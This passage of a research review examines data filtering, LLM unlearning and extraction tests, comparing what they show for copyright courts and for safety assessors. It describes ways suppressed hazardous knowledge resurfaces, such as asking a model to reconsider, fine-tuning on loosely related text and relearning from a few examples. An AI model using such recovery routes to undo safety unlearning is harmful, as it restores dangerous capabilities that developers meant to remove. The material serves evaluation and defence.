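These results come from one type of model, with one training run per model. They also can't be used to study the difference between wording and facts, because a protein sequence has no paraphrases. Still, the experiment is unusually clean evidence that specific training data gives a model a specific ability.

### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi developed DETER, a method that filters out documents on a subject and then uses some of them to train the model against it. They again tested on medicine, with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the most medical of the removed documents less probable.

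The researchers tested how long the effect lasted by training the models on medical research papers until they could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, about 20 times as many. At the smallest size, suppression only tripled the number. The loss of other abilities was limited, though it was greater in biology than in subjects further from medicine.

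Both amounts are tiny. At the usual ratio of words to tokens, 0.10 million tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a short novel. A model could hardly have learned all the medicine it had missed from so little text. It more probably picked up the vocabulary and style of research papers, which would make the papers easier to predict without teaching it much of their content. Glarou and Jaggi's result on medical questions supports this explanation. When the suppressed model could predict the papers as well as the unfiltered one, it still did worse on the questions than the model with filtering alone. Its ability to predict the text did not match its knowledge of the subject, as was also the case in several of the experiments on recitation and factual recall.

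Suppression is also a less direct test than filtering of where an ability comes from. DETER changes the weights using some of the removed documents, which a filtered model has never processed. If the DETER model does badly on medical questions, the cause may be the missing text, the training against it, or both. Only comparing the filtered and unfiltered models isolates the effect of leaving documents out.

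### Which documents produce which abilities

All these experiments show that a model's abilities in a subject depend heavily on the training text about that subject. But the researchers removed text on a very large scale. O'Brien and colleagues deleted about 35 million documents to lower a benchmark score by about 13 points, and Glarou and Jaggi deleted a fifth of their training text. None of these studies showed that removing a single paper eliminates an ability.

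Removing one document from 410 million would probably change an exam score by much less than the ordinary variation between training runs, because other documents often repeat what a paper says. The computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs came to $476,000, so retraining without each document in turn would be far too expensive.

The protein results suggest that the relevant data can be fairly narrow when a subject divides neatly into families. Such boundaries are harder to find in language. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for entire fields of science, but not for some niche scientific topics or for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains than for narrow behaviours. A narrow topic may be easy to reconstruct from the related material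 that a filter leaves in place.

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have also found filtering ineffective in at least one prominent case, OpenAI's gpt-oss family of open-weight models. The reason is hard to determine because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how they chose it. The filter may have missed too much, or the models may have learned the subject from text that looked harmless.

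A document's subject also doesn't reliably indicate what a model will learn from it. Rathi and Radford's classifier looked for text about medicine, but they point out that other text could improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question when models can acquire dangerous abilities from innocuous data, and how much data that would take. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) agree that research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

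None of the filtering studies tested how much of the removed text the unfiltered models could recite. They could probably recite very little of most of the biology papers, since models rarely memorize text that appears only a few times. If so, an extraction test would give nearly the same result for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, even though their scores on WMDP-Bio differ by 12 or 13 points. The researchers have released the models, so others could run the test.

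## What extraction tests can show about unlearning

Developers can filter training data only before training starts. If a publisher complains about a finished model, or an evaluation finds dangerous knowledge in it, the developer has to retrain the model at great expense or try to make it unlearn the material. A claim that unlearning worked can mean any of four things: the model no longer outputs the text, it can't recall the facts, it has lost an ability, or whatever was removed would be hard to restore. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for the others.

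### Four claims and one test

Suppose a developer says that its model has unlearned the baker's recipe. A tester gives the model the opening and tries to extract the rest. The model fails if it produces the text. For the last claim in the table, the tester first trains the model further, because testing the model as released can't show how easily someone could reverse the unlearning.

| Claim | If the model fails | If the model passes |
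|---|---|---|
| The text no longer comes out | The claim is false for that passage | The claim holds for the prompts and number of attempts tried |
| The model can't recall the facts | The claim is false for the facts in that passage | The model may still state the facts in other words |
| The ability is gone | The model can supply the passage but may be unable to apply it | The model may still have the ability |
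| Nobody can cheaply restore the content | The claim is false if the further training was cheap and didn't include the text | The claim holds for the kinds and amounts of training tried |

An extraction test is much better at showing that unlearning failed than that it worked, because a model that recites a recipe reveals its facts as well as its wording. But reciting the recipe doesn't prove that the developer left it in the training data, since a model can learn a passage from near-copies.

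A model can pass one test of unlearning and still retain knowledge it was trained to forget. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich released a model they had trained to forget Harry Potter, and it did well on their own measure of familiarity with the books. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* confirmed that result but found that the model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original model.

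### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to people using the word "unlearning" for two different goals. One is removal, which takes the influence of chosen training data out of a model. The other is suppression, which makes a model, or the product built around it, less likely to output chosen content.

The reference method for removal is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Other methods use less computing power. Some reduce the amount of retraining, and others adjust the weights and come with a mathematical proof that the result resembles a retrained model. But researchers developed nearly all of these for models that sort inputs into categories, and they don't transfer easily to large language models. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore aim only to suppress the content. They train the finished model a little further,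 edit its weights or filter its output, without guaranteeing that the content is gone from the weights. Bogen and colleagues think these methods resemble safety training more than unlearning.

They also distinguish observed information from latent information. Observed information appears in the training data in a form someone can point to, such as a paragraph, a photograph or a phone number. Latent information consists of patterns that a model learns across many documents and can use to produce something new. The sentence about the trembling custard is observed information, while general knowledge of how water affects dough is latent because the model learned it from thousands of recipes.

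Developers can find observed information in a dataset and delete it before training. They can't do this with latent information, because no single document contains it. Extraction tests can't detect latent information either, because there is no original text to compare with the output.

Even perfect removal doesn't guarantee that the unwanted output will stop. A model retrained without a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like, and it may generate that one. Bogen and colleagues' best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs of the character, and the model can still draw something very like him.

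This causes problems for both sides of a copyright claim. Bogen and colleagues argue that a developer can't rule out an author's book as the cause by retraining the model without it and showing that the disputed passage still comes out, because the remaining data may contain other copies of the book or works based on it. If the passage disappears, that isn't conclusive either, since two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs. Suppressing the output with a filter doesn't remove the information from the product, because the filter has to recognize a protected character to block it. A broad filter will also block parodies and other lawful uses.

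For safety, the main difficulty is deciding what to remove. A developer can delete the few items that are dangerous in themselves, but many dangers come from latent information, as in Bogen and colleagues' example of high-school chemistry. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models, and the WMDP questions don't test for that.

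Bogen and colleagues' argument covers what these methods can guarantee, but not how well they work in practice. Measuring that requires experiments that score text and facts separately.

### Scoring text and facts separately

*MUSE* (2024) introduced a benchmark that does this. According to *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), one part of the benchmark uses BBC news articles from after the release of Llama 2, so Llama 2 can't have learned them in its original training. Researchers train a version of the model on the articles, then try to make it unlearn a randomly chosen share of them.

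*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes three scores. For the verbatim score, the tester gives the model the opening of an article it should have forgotten and uses ROUGE-L to measure the overlap between its continuation and the original. For the knowledge score, the tester asks questions about the same articles and uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with the correct ones. GPT-4 wrote the questions and was told to make them impossible to answer from common knowledge alone. The third score uses questions about articles the model is supposed to remember.

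The most useful comparison is with a model trained only on the articles to be kept. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for this model and for several unlearning methods, including the paper's own, GUARD-IT. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version that treats that text as an example of what not to write.

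| Model | Verbatim score, forgotten articles | Knowledge score, forgotten articles | Knowledge score, kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| GUARD-IT | 19.9 | 0.7 | 55.3 |

A model unlearned with NPO gets a perfect verbatim score and would pass any extraction test, yet it still answers questions about the forgotten articles better than a model that never trained on them. Its knowledge score on those articles fell by 20 points, from 63.9 to 43.9, but this may have little to do with unlearning those articles in particular, because its score on the articles it was meant to keep also fell, by 17.7 points.

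GUARD-IT has the opposite result. Its verbatim score is almost the same as that of the model trained without the articles, but its knowledge score is far lower. A tester who looked only at continuations would think it behaved as though it had never seen the articles, and would miss that it can't answer even the questions that the other model could guess or work out from related news.

The figures also show that zero is the wrong target. Any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the original, which is probably why the model trained without the articles scores 20.8. A score of zero suggests that the output is empty or garbled. Gradient ascent scored zero on everything because it ruined the model.

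### Facts that other documents share

A model made to unlearn a document should keep the facts it also learned from other sources. If a newspaper asks a developer to remove its report of an earthquake, the model should still know about the earthquake. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to test this, using profiles of 120 invented professors. They wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview, a feature story and a list. Each document covers the same 60 professors, plus 12 who appear in no other document.

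The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents, then tried nine ways of making it unlearn the first. They also trained a model on only the other four. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for answers to questions about each group of facts. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a model's internal activity on the target subject in a random direction. Task arithmetic for unlearning (TAU) uses gradient ascent on the most heavily memorized passages, then subtracts the weight changes that training on the document would cause.

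| Model | Only in the forgotten document | In all five documents | Only in one kept document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

The second row supports Bogen and colleagues' point about retraining. Leaving out the document almost eliminated the model's knowledge of facts found only there, but the model could still answer questions about the 60 shared professors, who make up five sixths of the people in the deleted document.

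TAU reduced verbatim overlap with the forgotten document more than any other method, so an extraction test would rank it first. But its score on the facts it was supposed to remove was still five times that of the model trained without the document, and it destroyed most of the shared knowledge it was supposed to protect. Its scores on the two sets of facts ended up only six points apart. Jeung and colleagues conclude that most methods remove the wording but often fail to remove the facts without damaging shared knowledge.

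The comparison between methods is less reliable than this general result. Jeung and colleagues tried to equalize the damage by stopping each method after the first pass in which the score on facts unique to the kept documents fell below 70. But the final scores ranged from 50.7 to 69.6, so TAU's large loss of shared knowledge may be partly due to stopping too late.

### A method that works on both kinds of content

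GUARD-IT (May 2026) offers the strongest evidence that one mechanism can control both memorized facts and hazardous knowledge. Turani and colleagues tested it mainly on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Before anyone uses the model, software sorts the material to be forgotten into topics and records the model's average internal activity on each one. When a user asks a question, a small separate model checks whether it is close in meaning to any of these topics. If it is, GUARD-IT turns the main model's internal state away from the recorded pattern. It does not intervene on other questions, and it never changes the model's weights.

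Turani and colleagues then applied the same design to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using the open-weight model Zephyr 7B. Accuracy fell from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. With RMU, an unlearning method developed specifically for hazardous knowledge, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 28.20 per cent and the MMLU score was 57.50.

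Adjusted for guessing, Zephyr's score fell from about 24 per cent to 2 per cent after unlearning, and the remaining 2 per cent could be due to chance. The unlearning technique, which was designed for memorized facts, had removed nearly all the knowledge measured by this proxy for hazardous ability.

But a multiple-choice score can't show why the model fails. A model scores about 25 per cent whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but can't use it on these questions. Here the model must still have the knowledge, because GUARD-IT doesn't change the weights, and Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the content is still in them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without GUARD-IT. The small change on MMLU is also less impressive than it looks, since most MMLU questions have nothing to do with cybersecurity and should pass through unchanged.

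The result therefore shows that one mechanism can block access to both kinds of content, but not that a model stores them in the same way or that a lower extraction score predicts a lower hazard score. Turani and colleagues' comparisons are evidence against a general link. RMU worked well on the cybersecurity questions but hardly at all on the invented authors. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.01 before unlearning and 0.02 after RMU, compared with 0.61 when it was trained without the invented authors. Better settings might have raised RMU's score, but a method's success on hazardous questions doesn't ensure success on memorized facts.

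GUARD-IT also exposes a weakness in tests based on probabilities, because it can lower an extraction probability to the level expected of a model that never saw the text, without changing any weights. On a model with 1 billion parameters, it scored 0.68 for forgetting, slightly more than the 0.62 of a model trained without the material to be forgotten. These tests can still detect knowledge behind a simple refusal. When Turani and colleagues kept the topic check but had it add only an instruction to decline, the model still gave the true answers a high probability and scored 0.13.

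Suppression can also leave a trace if it makes the targeted material too hard for the model to predict. Before unlearning, five standard techniques could distinguish the targeted material from unseen material almost perfectly, because the model predicted the targeted material better. With GUARD-IT on, the model predicted it worse than unseen material, so four of the five techniques ranked the two in the wrong order about three times in four. A tester who knew about the defence could reverse those rankings and be right about 75 per cent of the time. A matched comparison with unseen text can therefore reveal what a developer has tried to hide, if the tester looks for probabilities that are too low as well as too high.

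### Asking the model to think again

In most unlearning tests, the model answers each question once. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested what happens when a user follows up. They applied gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, using WMDP's biology questions, and then asked the models to reconsider their answers without saying whether the answers were right.

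With Llama, this simple request restored many correct answers. Accuracy rose from 24.98 to 41.48 per cent after gradient ascent, and from 24.90 to 47.76 per cent after NPO. After RMU, it stayed at about 27 per cent. Asking the original model to reconsider did not help, as its accuracy fell from 66.93 to 65.51 per cent. Zephyr recovered less, with gains of between 0.4 and 11.2 points for the different versions of gradient ascent and NPO.

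In another test, Pan and Wang told the models when their first answer was wrong and had them choose again from the other three options, where a random guess is right a third of the time. The Llama model that had undergone gradient ascent chose correctly in 67.54 per cent of these cases. Allowing for guesses, that is equivalent to knowing about 51 per cent of the answers, compared with 56 per cent for the original model on the full set of questions. If the questions it first got wrong were typical, the model had kept about nine tenths of its measurable knowledge, even though its first answers were no better than chance.

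The unlearned model's score on MMLU, which covers many other subjects, also fell to about what guessing would give, from 57.36 to 24.81 per cent. Gradient ascent may therefore have mainly disrupted how the model picks an option and left most of its biology knowledge in place. A developer who reported only the first WMDP score would have presented trouble with multiple-choice questions as lost knowledge.

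RMU's stability isn't clear evidence of removal either. The Llama model still scored 55.22 per cent on MMLU when it answered each question separately, but only 22.95 per cent after a conversation that included biology questions from WMDP. Pan and Wang interpret RMU's resistance as rigidity, since the model also became less likely to revise its answers when told they were wrong. When the researchers ruled out its first choice, the model did no better than chance or only slightly better, so it may also have lost some knowledge. Their experiments can't distinguish rigidity from lost knowledge, and they cover only multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models.

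### Bringing back what a model seemed to forget

Further training is a stronger test than a follow-up question. In relearning, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on a small amount of text to see whether the lost content returns. The text must not contain that content, or the model could learn it again from the text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used loosely related material and found that it could restore both copied passages and answers about hazardous subjects.

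To test unlearning of copied passages, researchers made a model memorize text from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it unlearn the same text. After that, they trained it on general information about the main characters, with no text from the novels, and it reproduced memorized passages again. Character descriptions can't teach a model the exact sentences of a novel, so those sentences must have remained in the weights. An extraction test run before the extra training could have missed them.

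In a related experiment, the model was trained on excerpts about other characters, with every sentence that named Hermione Granger left out. It could then give her name again in answer to questions. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when the earlier unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been more thorough. Stronger unlearning therefore makes recovery less likely, even if the method doesn't fully remove the content.

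Hu and colleagues also used gradient ascent to suppress the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge covered by WMDP. They removed the answer options from 70 of the questions so that the models had to write their own answers, which GPT-4 then scored. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning. Training on general public text that didn't directly answer any of the questions raised it to 6.2, close to the score before unlearning.

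This improvement is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the return of the Harry Potter passages. The score measures how relevant an answer is to the question, and some of the unlearned model's answers were garbled, so part of the improvement could come from the model writing coherently again. General text on a subject might also help a model work out an answer it had never stored. To rule this out, a tester would have to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that training on unrelated text restored the performance of suppressed models but not filtered ones, which makes hidden knowledge a likely explanation for much of the recovery.

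Deeb and Roger designed a cleaner test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They divided the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group wouldn't help in guessing the other. They then fine-tuned the model on the first group and asked about the second. If unlearning had removed both groups, this fine-tuning shouldn't have restored the second. But for facts learned in pretraining, it recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy that models had on the second group before unlearning.

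In the baker's recipe example, this would mean teaching the model the amount of salt and testing whether it could then give the rising time. The rising time can't be worked out from the amount of salt, so a correct answer is good evidence that it was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts through recent fine-tuning. MUSE, TOFU and DUSK all involve teaching the model new material and then trying to remove it, so success on these benchmarks may not carry over to knowledge from a model's original training, which is where most hazardous knowledge would come from.

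### Removing a skill

Hazardous knowledge includes skills as well as facts, and a skill has no single sentence to extract. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026), Proud and Fram tested whether existing methods could remove a chosen ability, withstand attempts to restore it, and leave related skills intact. They used harmless substitutes for hazardous knowledge, such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the methods they tested did all three.

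Some facts survived unlearning even though the usual test didn't reveal them. After the deepest edits with RMU, the models did badly at ranking possible completions of a sentence. But when the researchers asked about each candidate separately and ranked the candidates by the probability of "Yes", the correct answer came first every time. Those edits also damaged other abilities too much to count as a success.

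A second, similar-looking result is much weaker evidence. Models trained to refuse 159 geography questions picked the right answer from a list in 90.8 per cent of the cases where the list contained it. But a smaller model had written the lists, and its most frequent answers were right 85.2 per cent of the time across all 159 questions, compared with 83.7 per cent for the refusing models. The lists may therefore have supplied much of the information.

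Proud and Fram's Perl experiments bear most directly on extraction tests, because they compared the probability that each model gave to correct solutions with its ability to do the task, tested by running the programs it wrote. With NPO, models that had crossed a set threshold on the probability measure had lost only 8 to 15 per cent of their original success rate. With RepNoise, another method, models that crossed the same threshold had lost 76 to 93 per cent. The probability of a known solution was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could still program.

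The methods were also hard to control. When the researchers applied RMU to every layer of a model, the share of problems it solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent in six training steps. Broad edits like this often damaged the model's ability to use Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. When the researchers edited a single layer, they could stop at the chosen level without excessive damage in all five attempts. But all five models regained at least half of their lost ability after further training on only eight examples.

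Those examples were Perl problems, so the models may have partly relearned the skill from scratch. But eight examples are very few for that, and the speed of the recovery suggests much of the skill had remained. Either way, the claim that nobody can easily restore the ability was false for these models. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training can't by itself currently support the safety case for an open-weight model. They didn't test real hazardous skills or the largest models, and methods that work on those could still emerge.

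They also found a reason to be careful about which copy of a model a developer tests. Developers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with less precise 16-bit numbers. The rounding can erase small changes to the weights, including those made by gentle unlearning. In early Perl experiments, the fall in the probability of correct solutions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the models during training. Some of the difference may come from the less precise arithmetic used to run the copies. A developer could still run an honest extraction test at the end of training, get a low score, and release a 16-bit copy that has lost part of the unlearning.

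## What copyright courts and safety assessors need from a measure

A test that fails to extract text from a model may be enough for a judge to rule for the developer but of little use to a safety assessor. The judge has to decide whether the developer copied particular works named in a lawsuit. The assessor has to decide, often before release, whether the model could help someone cause mass harm, and has no list of passages to check.

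### Expression, facts and similarity

American copyright law protects expression but not facts or ideas, and European law makes a similar distinction for chatbots. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on whether Google's Gemini chatbot infringes press publishers' rights when it answers users from live news articles. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the opinion leaves facts free to use, but an answer that closely follows an article's phrasing can infringe.

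American courts judge infringement by substantial similarity, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* describes how their methods differ. One federal appeals court compares objective features of the works, then asks how an ordinary observer would respond to them. Another has asked whether the defendant took too much of what pleases an ordinary listener.

Copyright law sets no minimum number of matching words, so the 50-token match that researchers use as evidence of memorization has no special legal status. Many models can recite a book's copyright notice because the same wording appears in many books, but doing so wouldn't infringe. A short passage can infringe, however, if it contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. A court might also find infringement in a story that reuses a novel's characters and events in new sentences, which would score zero on an extraction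 test.

### Why it matters whether the model is a copy

Most lawsuits against AI developers concern the copies they make for training or the text their models produce. Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to whether the trained model is itself a copy. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, making the model infringes copyright unless a defence applies, even if nobody ever prompts it to recite the book. Every duplicate of the weights infringes too. A developer that publishes its weights would therefore face more liability than one that keeps them on its own servers, which they consider bad policy. Courts could also order a model destroyed, as plaintiffs have requested in many cases. If the weights contain only information from which the model might assemble the novel, the output may infringe but the model probably doesn't.

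The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned in 2025 that weights are fixed in a physical medium, so anything they contain is also a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no court decision for this. The argument also leaves open the harder question of when weights "contain" a work. American courts haven't decided that question, although they have generally rejected the claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on protected works.

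### Rulings in Munich and London

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against two OpenAI companies in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. The plaintiff, GEMA, manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court agreed that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the court treated this memorization as a reproduction under copyright law and ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

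EU law lets people copy works to analyse text and data, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the Munich court did not apply this exception to memorized lyrics. The court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters as one way to comply. A filter would stop the lyrics from reaching users but leave them in the weights, which may not be enough if memorization is itself the infringement.

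OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno over six well-known songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the decisive facts were that the model had memorized the songs and reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, a statement by the winning side, describes outputs that largely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. Neither Munich judgment is final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the OpenAI case as still under appeal in August, and JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*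 reported that the Suno judgment was not yet enforceable.

An English court reached the opposite result a week before the OpenAI ruling, in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its main claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. The judge ruled that a model that has never stored or reproduced any copyright work is not an infringing copy, according to Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

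In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and no court had previously considered how it applies to an AI model. Getty was due to argue the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

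The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch, describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the Getty ruling. It reports that the Munich court heard research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which keeps a recognizable copy while discarding some detail. But the disagreement is partly about evidence. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. They also cite researchers who extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. A court that accepted such evidence might reject the premise that the model stores no works, and could then reach a different result without disputing the English judge's reading of the law.

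The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. When the Munich court ruled on the lyrics, it expected the Gemini case to clarify the law, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) reports that Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses training and the status of a trained model anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, a ruling on memorized works will probably wait for another case, perhaps OpenAI's appeal.

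### How easily someone can extract the work

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. They start from the legal requirement that a copy be "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work from it. A word processor can produce any novel, but only if the user types it in, so nobody would say the program contains the novel. A compressed music file does contain a song, even though the song is encoded, because a player can recover it every time.

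They argue that a language model can resemble either, depending on the book. Llama 3.1 70B can repeatably generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, so they expect a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. When they prompted the same model with the opening of *Sandman Slim*, they recovered nothing close to the original. They conclude that, as far as current methods can show, the model contains no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

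The cases in between are difficult. Suppose a memorized passage appears once in 1,000 attempts. Nobody would say that the other 999 outputs were stored in the model, so it seems odd to say so of the one that matches a book. But each of the others might have had only a one-in-100-million chance, which would make the memorized passage 100,000 times as likely as any of them. Lemley and Cooper see merit in both arguments. They tentatively conclude that if a work takes thousands of attempts to extract, the model probably contains no copy in the legal sense, even though researchers would rightly say that it has memorized the work.

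Counting attempts can overstate the effort needed to extract a passage. If a passage has an extraction probability of 0.1 per cent but is still the most probable continuation, a program that searches for the most probable text may find it on the first try. A court would therefore also need to know how the tester generated the text.

The prediction is uncertain. Lemley has also represented defendants in some of the cases the article discusses, although he had no clients when it was completed. The Munich court's attention to simple prompts fits the prediction, but its finding that memorization creates a copy rests on European law, which doesn't bind American courts. Some lawyers deny that a model contains works at all. Pinsent Masons summarizes their view as saying that a model stores information in scattered fragments and assembles an output only in response to a prompt. Haviv and colleagues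 make a related argument, comparing extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. There, a separate system turns the signals into a picture and may supply part of it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction uses no such system, because the model generates the text itself and a careful test rules out the prompt as the source. This reply is strongest for a long, distinctive passage, which a short prompt could not have supplied.

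Even if a model is a copy, its developer might not be liable. Two federal judges in California found in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Lemley and Cooper think the same reasoning could protect memorized text that the model never outputs. They also suggest that a court could dismiss a copy as trivial if safeguards make it very hard to extract, though this would extend current law. In the Suno case, the Munich court applied American law itself and rejected a fair use defence, so these arguments may not succeed everywhere.

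If courts treated a model as a copy of a text only when the text was easy to extract, failed extraction tests would carry more weight in court than they do in research. Researchers can't conclude from a failed test that the model hasn't memorized the text, but repeated failures by competent testers would nearly settle whether extraction is easy. The answer could later change even if the model didn't, because a better extraction method might make the same weights count as a copy.

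### How a safety framework sets its thresholds

Safety assessors start from the harm a model could contribute to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI, uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI.

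Under the framework, assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a model's capabilities together with its deployment environment, the source of the threat and society's resilience. The same knowledge score can therefore be acceptable for one release and not for another. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards. The framework therefore recommends requiring action at a lower level of measured capability for open-weight models. Lemley and Cooper also expect open-weight developers to face greater legal exposure, but for an unrelated reason, the number of copies people make.

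None of these considerations depends on who wrote a document or whether the model repeats its sentences. A developer may owe a publisher damages because its model recites a whole novel, even though this puts no one in danger. A model that gives a user one critical quantity for a weapon, in its own words, may do serious harm without infringing anyone's copyright.

The most relevant evidence for a threshold of this kind shows whether a model gives a malicious user substantial help. Developers sometimes have to act before this evidence is conclusive. Several added safeguards in 2025, treating the lack of proof that their models were safe as a reason to act. A copyright plaintiff, by contrast, usually has to prove that copying occurred.

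Calling the thresholds red lines makes them sound more settled than they are. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models, and that nobody had previously set out thresholds specific to such models. Z.AI develops the kind of models the framework covers, so it has a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set.

### False alarms and missed cases

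Cooper and colleagues designed their memorization test to limit false claims. They draw no conclusion about a passage that fails, and they state that the test puts no limit on how much memorized text it misses. This design is sensible for proving a specific accusation, because one well-supported passage can be enough and missed passages do not weaken it.

The same design can leave a safety assessor almost as uncertain as before. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model knows a certain dangerous procedure. An extraction test gives a false alarm for only one in 1,000 models that lack the knowledge, but detects it in only one in five models that have it. If the model recites the procedure, the probability that it has the knowledge rises to 99.5 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability is

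(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.44

The assessor's estimated probability that the model has the dangerous knowledge has fallen from 50 per cent to 44 per cent. Eliminating false alarms would hardly change this. To bring the probability down to 5 per cent, the test would have to detect the knowledge in about 95 per cent of the models that have it.

A detection rate of one in five isn't unusually low. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 100,000 attempts at each passage would find less than a fifth of the text that Cooper and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. An extraction test would probably miss a larger share of hazardous knowledge, since a model can know a fact without having memorized any passage that states it.

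Missed cases and false alarms matter in both fields, though to different degrees. A developer that wants to avoid copyright lawsuits also fears missed cases, but can't test everything. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1 per cent of the books in the Books3 collection on Llama models took more than a year of processor time. In safety, false alarms could mean losing the benefits of open-weight models, among which Concordia AI and Z.AI list independent safety research, private use on local computers and support for neglected languages. Flagging every model with a good knowledge of chemistry would sacrifice those benefits without identifying the dangerous models.

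### Standards that both fields could share

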